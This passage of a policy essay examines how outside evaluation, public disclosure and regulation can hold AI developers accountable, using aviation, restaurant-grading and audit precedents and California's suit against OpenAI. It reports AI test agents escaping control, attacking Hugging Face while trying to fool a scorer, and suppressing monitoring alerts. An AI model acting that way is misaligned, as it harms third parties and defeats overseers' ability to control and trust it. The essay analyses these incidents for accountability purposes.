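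In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admitted that they had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They wrote that this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but that they stood by their substantive claims. METR has its own interest in being invited back, but even an evaluator that never wanted to work with OpenAI again might soften a report to keep companies open to outside scrutiny.

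Readers can't tell which passages the researchers softened. One remedy would be to publish the company's comments and the researchers' replies, with any secrets removed. The company could then correct mistakes, and readers could see where it had asked for a gentler tone.

### How much the public gained

Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to disclose so much, and that letting outside researchers in was also voluntary. Without them, the public would have had a less accurate explanation of the attack and little reason to doubt the agents' records. OpenAI also allowed the researchers to publish findings that made its models look worse.

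Critics can reasonably reply that OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates they could examine, supplied the evidence and had the power to redact the result. The agreed questions were almost entirely about the agents and left out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, which would help answer the first two of these omitted questions.

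The investigation therefore supports the claim that outsiders can find and publish what a company's report gets wrong or leaves out. It gives much weaker support for relying on invited outsiders to hold a company to account, because they had no right to ask about most of what OpenAI itself had done. The victim had also already made the attack public. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the company could have kept the incident secret and invited nobody.

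### How air-accident investigators get their evidence

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate an air accident without an invitation. The airline must report the accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. The NTSB can subpoena documents and testimony, and its own laboratory reads the flight recorders that the law requires airliners to carry. METR had no such powers, though California's suit and the official inquiries may bring out more evidence.

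The NTSB does rely on manufacturers and airlines to help establish the facts, because they know their aircraft best, but it keeps them out of the final analysis. It can also punish them for breaking its rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a door panel that had blown out in flight, after Boeing discussed the case with reporters. In OpenAI's case, only the company could cut off the other side's access.

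Air-accident investigators also keep some evidence confidential. The NTSB publishes transcripts of relevant cockpit conversations but not the recordings, much as Wijk and colleagues published excerpts and paraphrases of the agents' reasoning. But the NTSB decides for itself which parts of a conversation are relevant.

Legal powers are of little use if the evidence doesn't exist. Boeing could find no record of its staff removing the door panel and putting it back without the bolts that held it. OpenAI kept far more, but its transcripts had gaps, and the copies it supplied gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them from clues such as an agent checking the clock. Most of their estimates were accurate to within a minute, but in one test they were off by about nine hours. A flight recorder stores the time with its other data and is built to survive a crash. An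 equivalent for AI agents would also have to be kept where the agents could not alter it.

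## Whether published findings inform the public

The outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack is 91 pages long. Publication let anyone read it, but the argument's fifth premise also requires that the findings reach people who can use them. Governments have made organisations publish facts about themselves for decades, so there is some evidence on when publication achieves this.

### How disclosure works

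In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared 18 disclosure policies, including nutrition labels and public lists of the toxic chemicals that factories release. They describe disclosure as a cycle that starts when an organisation publishes a fact about itself. People notice it, understand it and change what they do, for instance by buying something else. The organisation then has to notice the change, work out the reason for it, and improve. The policy fails if any of these steps fails.

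Most people put limited effort into a decision and settle for a good enough choice. Fung and colleagues therefore think people use new information only if it fits the way they already decide. The information has to help with something they want, reach them when and where they are choosing, and be easy to understand.

American rules on dangerous chemicals at work meet few of these conditions. Since 1983 employers have had to post a data sheet for each hazardous substance, but one study found that workers could understand only about 60% of the information. Even workers who understand a sheet may be unable to avoid the chemical, because it is hard to change jobs or persuade a manager to use something else.

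Disclosure can also change people's behaviour without achieving its goal. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels have changed what these shoppers buy but haven't reduced heart disease.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are a well-known example of successful disclosure. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade after its hygiene inspection: an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, and a C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but now restaurants had to display the result in the window, at least in cities that adopted the county's rule.

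Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied 13,544 of these restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Average scores rose from about 75 to 90. Two changes to the county's scoring during this time explained roughly ten points of the rise, and Jin and Leslie attributed another 4.4 points to compulsory cards.

Customers also responded to the cards, which gave owners a financial reason to clean their kitchens. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on changes in its hygiene. Under the compulsory rule, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year on average. It rose by 0.7% at B-grade restaurants and fell by 1% at C-grade ones.

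But higher scores could have meant more lenient inspectors. After the cards appeared, a suspiciously large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were ignoring violations at restaurants that would otherwise have narrowly missed an A. So they also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses with admissions for other digestive disorders, in Los Angeles and in the rest of California, from 1995 to 1999. They estimated that compulsory cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

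### The salmonella outbreak

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) tested the health finding with much more data, including hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports back to 1964. It found that southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, probably caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's hospital data began.

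Salmonella then declined across the region, including in counties that had not changed their rules on grading. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade restaurants at all:

| Year | Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

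Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. The method showed a benefit of about the same size there.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, accepted that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly larger than in the rest of southern California, but suggested that the cards might have had benefits beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give good reasons to doubt this. The decline began years before the cards were introduced. Inspectors also needed months to visit every restaurant in Los Angeles, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually. Instead, the method showed an equally large effect across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998.

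Handan-Nader, Ho and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of restaurant grades in King County, which includes Seattle. In *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* they report that the grades had no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or how restaurants handled food, although they may have encouraged slightly more people to report problems. In New York City, by contrast, salmonella infections fell by about 5% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced letter grades.

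Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so there is still decent evidence that diners noticed a simple grade and acted on it. It is much less certain that the Los Angeles cards made anyone healthier. This weakens Fung and colleagues' account too, because they treated the Los Angeles cards as a model of good disclosure.

### Where AI evaluations differ from restaurant grades

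A restaurant's hygiene grade card hangs where people decide whether to eat there. Findings about AI models are mostly in system cards and on evaluators' websites, so someone choosing a chatbot would have to know the findings exist and look for them. Fung and colleagues expect people to make that effort when buying a house or a car, but not for everyday choices.

People may also fail to notice that results are missing. When some cities in Los Angeles County at first let restaurants decide whether to display their hygiene grade cards, customers did not seem to avoid restaurants without one. Jin and Leslie suspect that customers assumed the inspector had not visited yet. An AI company that publishes no results may get the same benefit of the doubt.

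People who find the results still have to interpret them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a government guide, asks evaluators to explain what a test is for, how it works, which version of the model they tested and how uncertain the results are. It gives the example of one model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly and another that answers 87. The gap may be luck, because the 100 questions are only a sample of those the evaluator could have asked. On similar questions, the first model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, and the same method gives a range of about 79% to 92% for the second. If each model answered its own random set of questions, the evaluator would need about 600 per model for a four-point gap to be convincing at the usual 95% standard.

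Readers also need to know whether a high score is good news. It is on a mathematics test, but on a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a high score is alarming unless the safeguards work. If the company has changed its test set-up, even an expert may be unable to tell whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one.

Acting on the results is harder still. A diner who avoids a C-grade restaurant is probably a little safer, but someone who cancels a chatbot subscription because the model could help terrorists is not, since the terrorists can still use it. Switching to another model makes sense when a fault mainly affects the user, such as bad medical advice. When the risk falls on everyone, the useful responses are political, like voting or supporting a campaign. One person's contribution to these is tiny, so individuals have little practical reason to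 spend time reading about the risk.

The company may also misjudge why its customers leave. A restaurant that dropped from an A to a C could link a change in sales to the grade. If an AI company loses subscribers after a critical report, it may not know whether they left because of the report, the price or a rival's new model.

### What people say they want

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 72% of Americans said independent experts should conduct safety tests and evaluations of AI systems before release, compared with 48% who said the government should and 37% who said each company should. The figures total more than 100% because many people chose more than one tester.

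People's distrust of business may explain some of this support. Gallup surveyed 3,007 American adults online in May 2025, and only 31% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. The question covered businesses in general, so it doesn't directly measure trust in OpenAI or Anthropic.

Other polls ask who should have power over AI rather than who should test it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked American adults who should determine how advanced AI develops. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by AI companies. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports a poll that the AI Policy Institute ran for a news site. In that poll, 73% supported compulsory safety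 measures along with approval by a government board before release, only 7% preferred no regulation of developers, and the rest were unsure. But the popular option combined several policies, so the poll can't show how many people wanted each one.

None of these questions measures what people know. In another Gallup survey, conducted in June 2026, 68% of 3,152 American adults described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. Someone can give that answer because they use a chatbot every day, without having heard of METR or read any test results.

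Researchers could measure whether an evaluation informs people by asking them the same factual questions before and after it comes out, such as whether OpenAI's instructions had allowed its agents to attack Hugging Face. They could also copy the King County trial by sending a summary to a random half of a group of business customers and later comparing what the two halves bought. High support for independent testing doesn't show that the findings inform people, because people can want someone to check AI models and never look at the results.

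### Journalists, customers and other intermediaries

Most people will learn about an evaluation from someone else, if they learn about it at all. Fung and colleagues say disclosure can work this way if the information is useful to the people who act on others' behalf. For example, community groups can use data on bank lending to press banks for better treatment of their neighbourhoods.

Journalists have to choose which parts of a report to pass on. When SecureBio published a disclosure about its tests of OpenAI's Astra, NPR reported the facts about time. OpenAI had agreed to five business days and gave four, while the evaluators' standard, AEF-1, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Anyone can understand these facts without knowing biology, and they are a good reason to treat the results with caution. But NPR's passage on the disclosure does not mention what SecureBio found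 about Astra, so a listener would not learn from it whether the model was dangerous.

News coverage of the Hugging Face attack was selective too. Axios reported on the warnings OpenAI had missed, and Mother Jones wrote about OpenAI's control over the outside investigation. Both subjects are important, and both concern the company's conduct, which is easier to explain than the behaviour of 1,200 agents. The investigators' finding that the agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer takes several paragraphs to explain.

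Business customers share some of a model's risks, so they have more reason than ordinary users to read published findings in detail. Their insurers do too, because they lose money if they underestimate the risk. But these groups' interests only partly match the public's. A hospital choosing a model wants to know how often it gives doctors wrong information. The hospital has much less reason to care whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, although its patients might care about that. Findings about such risks depend more on journalists, campaigners and legislators to draw attention to them.

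Fung and colleagues warn that intermediaries may exaggerate information to serve their own aims. Some people also have no intermediary. Workers with a union can ask its representatives to explain a chemical data sheet, but well over 90% of American workplaces had no union when *Full Disclosure* came out. The policies that improved over time tended to be those where strong groups represented the people who used the information.

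AI itself is becoming an intermediary between published findings and the public. According to Gallup, more than twice as many Americans have asked an AI for help with AI as have asked another person. If someone asks a chatbot whether its latest safety evaluation was reassuring, the answer comes from a product of the company under evaluation. Even the Hugging Face investigators struggled to catch their AI agents' errors, and an ordinary user would be much less likely to catch a chatbot's.

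### Seals of approval and false confidence

A seal of approval would be much easier to notice and understand than a 91-page report. But Fung and colleagues point out that a simple rating leaves out complicated facts and replaces the user's judgement of what matters with the rater's. They think ratings are unlikely to work when the information does not fit a simple formula or when few people trust the rater. A model may be excellent at refusing requests about weapons but poor at staying within its instructions, so a single grade cannot give both a hospital and a software company the information they need.

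People may also read more into a seal than the evaluator meant, just as some mistook METR's early pilots for oversight. NPR reports that AI companies pledged in the White House Accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A customer who hears that a model was independently evaluated may assume it passed, even if the evaluator was rushed and published no verdict.

This kind of false confidence can do more harm than the evaluation prevents. Suppose an evaluation leads a company to cut the rate of dangerous errors in its model's medical advice by a third. If the resulting seal leads people to ask the model twice as many medical questions, the number of dangerous errors rises by a third. A pass mark also tempts everyone involved to aim for it, as the cluster of Los Angeles restaurants at exactly 90 points suggests.

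Norval and colleagues (2022) warn that publishing too much information can hide the useful parts and leave people understanding less. It is better to publish different amounts of detail for different readers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that the public get enough to understand the results safely, that governments and other trusted bodies see more sensitive material, and that developers get the full findings, including vulnerabilities. The public version should still include the evaluator's methods, limits and conflicts of interest, so that experts can judge the main result for everyone else.

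The dispute over restaurant grades shows why detail matters even if hardly anyone reads it. Few Los Angeles residents are likely to have looked up salmonella reports for Orange County, but Ho and colleagues did, and they found the flaw in a famous result that nobody could have found from the grade cards in restaurant windows.

But the correction came 16 years after the original study. By then, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had adopted restaurant grades, and officials and commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified. AI companies replace their models within months, so experts would have to correct errors in an evaluation far faster to reach people still using the model.

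## Whether anything follows from a published finding

The argument's sixth premise is that a forum can impose consequences on a developer. The mildest is embarrassment, which needs no law. In one well-known case, embarrassment seems to have led AI companies to change how their products worked.

### Naming companies in public

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at MIT, tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photograph. She used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. She and Timnit Gebru published the results in February 2018 and named the companies. All three products were nearly perfect on men with lighter skin and far worse on women with darker skin.

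Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. Their paper, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), reports these error rates:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
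| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it. In 2018 each of them did better than either of the two companies it had not named.

This is good evidence that the audit made a difference, but the comparison wasn't an experiment. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from higher error rates. The comparison also involves only five companies, and IBM's error rate was closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. IBM ran its own test on a similar set of faces and reported a new error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured.

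In the eight years since these results, public embarrassment has led companies to improve some products, but it took mass protest or a regulator to stop particular uses of them. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms, which match faces rather than guess gender. Many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Amazon stopped selling its software to the police in June 2020, more than a year after *Actionable Auditing* and during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

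Publishing a finding is less likely to lead to a fix when it concerns a general-purpose model. The face audits produced one number per company, anyone with an ordinary account could check it, and the companies knew they could improve it by training on more varied faces. A more accurate product was also easier to sell. A company that learns its agents overstep their instructions, however, may not know how to stop them without making them less useful. Shame also works best when the public can compare rivals, but METR had to give up such comparisons to get access to four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

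No study of general-purpose models seems to have compared named and unnamed companies in this way. Anthropic corrected its risk reports after METR's questions, and OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses in its monitoring that METR and Redwood found. But both companies had invited the evaluators and presumably wanted to know what was wrong. When METR judged that Anthropic's report on automated research didn't adequately support its own conclusion, nothing obliged Anthropic to change its plans.

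### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them independently audited for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

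In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with no audit online may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. The employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

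The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 250 working days could be fined as much as $374,000. Most employers would worry about a fine that large if they expected to have to pay it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in the law's first two years. When the department checked 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

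Relying on complaints was a particularly bad choice here because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about, and they are least likely to know about it when the employer breaks the rule requiring disclosure. An AI law that relied on complaints would have the same weakness, because people outside a laboratory rarely know what its models did during testing.

### When an audit leads somewhere

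*AI auditing* (Abeba Birhane, Ryan Steed and colleagues, 2024) compared audits by academics, journalists, regulators, campaign groups, law firms and consultancies. It found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that the result depended on the institutions around an audit as well as its design and methods. So a better test doesn't by itself make consequences more likely.

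In October 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers on Facebook could stop Black, Hispanic or Asian American users from seeing a housing advertisement, although American law forbids racial discrimination in housing. Facebook promised to fix this, but when ProPublica tried again a year later, it could still buy such advertisements.

The government charged the company with discrimination in 2019. In June 2022 the company, by then called Meta, settled with the Justice Department. It paid $115,054, the maximum under the housing law but a trivial sum for Meta. The more important terms required Meta to give up one of its targeting tools and build a system to reduce racial disparities in who saw housing advertisements. An outside reviewer would check the results, and a court would supervise the agreement for four years.

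ProPublica's finding was simple, damning and easy to repeat, but publicity alone led only to a promise that Facebook didn't keep. A lasting change took more than five and a half years and required an existing law, an agency willing to use it and a court.

### The case for public authority

Some campaigners conclude that only public authorities can make AI companies accountable, and there are good reasons to think so. A voluntary scheme examines only the companies that agree to it, on terms they accept, so the company with the most to hide can stay out. METR said that its practices in 2025 would not be robust to a developer trying to game the process. A regulator can demand documents from an unwilling company and punish it for lying.

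Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public learned of last summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is not quite right about OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. It is more accurate for Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations months earlier. Nobody noticed at the time, and Anthropic found the break-ins only when it reviewed its records. No outside institution would have discovered them or could have required Anthropic to report them.

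Competition is another reason to require companies to act on findings. A company that delays a model after a bad evaluation may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same problem but hasn't been evaluated, so even managers who would like to wait have a reason not to. A rule that binds all the companies removes much of this disadvantage, at least where it applies.

The most fundamental reason concerns who has the right to decide whether other people should bear a risk. Evaluators can estimate the risk, but neither METR nor OpenAI has a mandate from the people who would bear it. An elected government does, however imperfectly, and voters can remove it.

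Penalties can also be large enough to matter to a big company. European law allows fines of up to 3% of an AI developer's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

### What governments do badly

The first difficulty is speed, because a model can be obsolete before a legislature has held a hearing about it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the main federal bill on advanced AI, calling Congress "a frustratingly slow process" in September 2026. Regulators can act faster once they have the power, but they still have to gather evidence and survive appeals.

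Governments are also short of experts. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, has no formal authorisation from Congress. The June 2026 draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre until 2029. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. More money would help the government hire, but the people it needs can earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting.

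A regulator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Freedman and Hadfield cite aviation as a model because Boeing can't decide alone whether its aircraft are fit to fly. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing kept important facts about a new flight-control system from the regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. After the second crash, the FAA did ground the whole fleet for 20 months. Today's AI evaluators are often better at testing than the FAA was in this case, but they have no such power.

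State evaluators can be secretive as well. Under California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), developers report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, but people can't obtain the reports through a public records request. The office will publish an anonymised summary once a year. Keeping the reports confidential may make companies more willing to report, and it keeps details from attackers, but it also makes it hard for a voter to tell whether the office ignored a warning.

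A shortage of experts and regulatory capture weaken the case for leaving evaluation entirely to governments more than they weaken the case for giving governments powers. A regulator short of experts could use an outside evaluator's findings, and a captured regulator would find it harder to do nothing once a finding was published.

### The present rules

Laws and proposals differ in how they combine outside evaluators with public power:

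| Rule and status | Who evaluates | Who chooses the evaluator | What the public sees | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice: in force, with fines on developers of general-purpose models possible since August 2026 | The developer and, under the code, usually outsiders too. The European Commission can run its own tests | The developer, or the Commission for its own tests | Summaries of developers' safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to reduce risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
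| California's SB 53: in force since January 2026 | The developer, which must say how far it used outsiders | The developer | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act: takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer | The developer | A safety framework and reports on models | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
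| Federal FRONTIER Act: bill introduced in July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers | Probably the developer, from a competitive market | Information about models | The government can revoke a verifier's licence, but has few early powers over developers |
| California's SB 813: proposal, 2025 text | Private bodies approved by the Attorney General | The developer, if it wants certification | The certifiers' annual reports | Loss of certification, and with it a defence against some injury claims |
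| California's AB 1405: proposal, 2025 text | Auditors enrolled with the state | The client | A register of auditors | Aimed at auditors' misconduct, not at developers |
| White House Accord: signed in September 2026 | An external auditor or evaluator | The company | No enforceable right to see the results | None in law |

The EU's rules come closest to satisfying the sixth premise, because the Commission can demand access to a model, test it and order changes. But much of the duty to use outside evaluators comes from the code of practice, which is voluntary and which Meta refused to sign. The code also exempts developers from this duty if they have looked for a qualified outside evaluator and found none, or if their new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed.

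SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer writes the framework and can choose to promise little in it.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on outsiders more than either state law does. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the June draft of the bill would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo audits twice a year by CAISI-certified verifiers. The version that Obernolte and his colleagues introduced on 23 July, H.R. 9925, also ties duties to a developer's size and requires independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

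Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, says the bill sets one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets competing verifiers improve their methods for judging whether a company meets it. Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield expect this to create a profession outside the laboratories and eventually let insurers price the risk. They don't explain how the market would avoid the problem credit rating agencies had, when banks could shop around for a generous rating. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, and that didn't keep audits honest while the plants chose and paid for them.

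Fathom wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without that power, a verifier could find a serious flaw and the developer could leave it unfixed for months.

In mid-September the bill was waiting for a committee hearing. Obernolte hoped for one in November and a vote on a larger package in December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

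The federal plan would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Saxena reports that the office of Lori Trahan, the bill's other main sponsor, says the plan would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). Critics of the June draft saw little difference between federalizing these laws and abolishing them. The plan would improve accountability if compulsory outside audits replaced company self-reports, but harm it if Congress weakened the audits and kept the ban on state laws.

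The White House Accord is formally the weakest of these arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports, but nobody can sue a company for breaking it. A public promise can still gain legal force indirectly, because consumer-protection law forbids companies to mislead people about what they do. If a signatory advertised its independent auditor and then kept essential records from that auditor, the FTC or a state could argue that the advertising was deceptive. But this also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

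### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI using much the same reasoning. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws rather than one written for AI. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state claims that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models. It also claims that unsafe testing, including the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, is a public nuisance, something that harms a whole community or a large number of people.

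The first claim is based on OpenAI's own safety promises. The complaint alleges that the company told the public it kept its experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, those policies include the continuous monitoring described in OpenAI's published safety framework.

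California argues in its nuisance claim that unsafe testing isn't useful enough to society to justify the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits it made from any misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it named.

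If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would come to only $400,000. The count could be much higher, because courts can treat each misleading message as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court accepted this way of counting when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. But as in the housing case, a court order changing how the company works would probably matter more than the penalties.

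OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep working with the attorney general's office. His complaint about fairness is reasonable, since Anthropic's and Meta's systems have also broken into places they shouldn't have, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

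California's suit against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's own statements. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the suit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a November research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and the company hasn't publicly described them all.

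Outside findings play a smaller part. The state's figure of about 700 attacking agents matches the count by the METR and Redwood investigators, and California says in its complaint that third parties, as well as OpenAI, have since identified similar incidents. METR has also testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). But California could probably have sued on the basis of Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's own reports, without any outside evaluation.

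OpenAI cites outside evaluation in its defence. Pusateri listed an independent report among the steps the company had taken since the attack, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. But the terms of that investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards, which are the subject of the suit, so the report can't show that they were adequate.

The count of more than 80 is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). So a state official got an important fact that voluntary disclosure and independent evaluation had not produced, but he got little beyond the number. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents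 it knew about. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Legal powers to demand evidence evidently don't produce it quickly. But the state sued less than seven weeks after serving its subpoena at the end of September, and a court can now order OpenAI to hand over more.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Reuters reported the same month that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, but according to Axios that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. In October eight states sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused to children and other vulnerable people. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out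 in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states did not wait for federal rules on AI.

California's use of OpenAI's disclosures could make companies more reluctant to publish bad news. The Software Alliance gave a similar warning about internal evaluations. A company's lawyers may now ask why it should disclose an incident nobody else has noticed. Aviation has a partial answer, since American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to a confidential programme run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that promptly report near misses and punish those that conceal them. It would also need someone able to discover what a company had left out, such as an evaluator with access to its records and a duty to report to the regulator.
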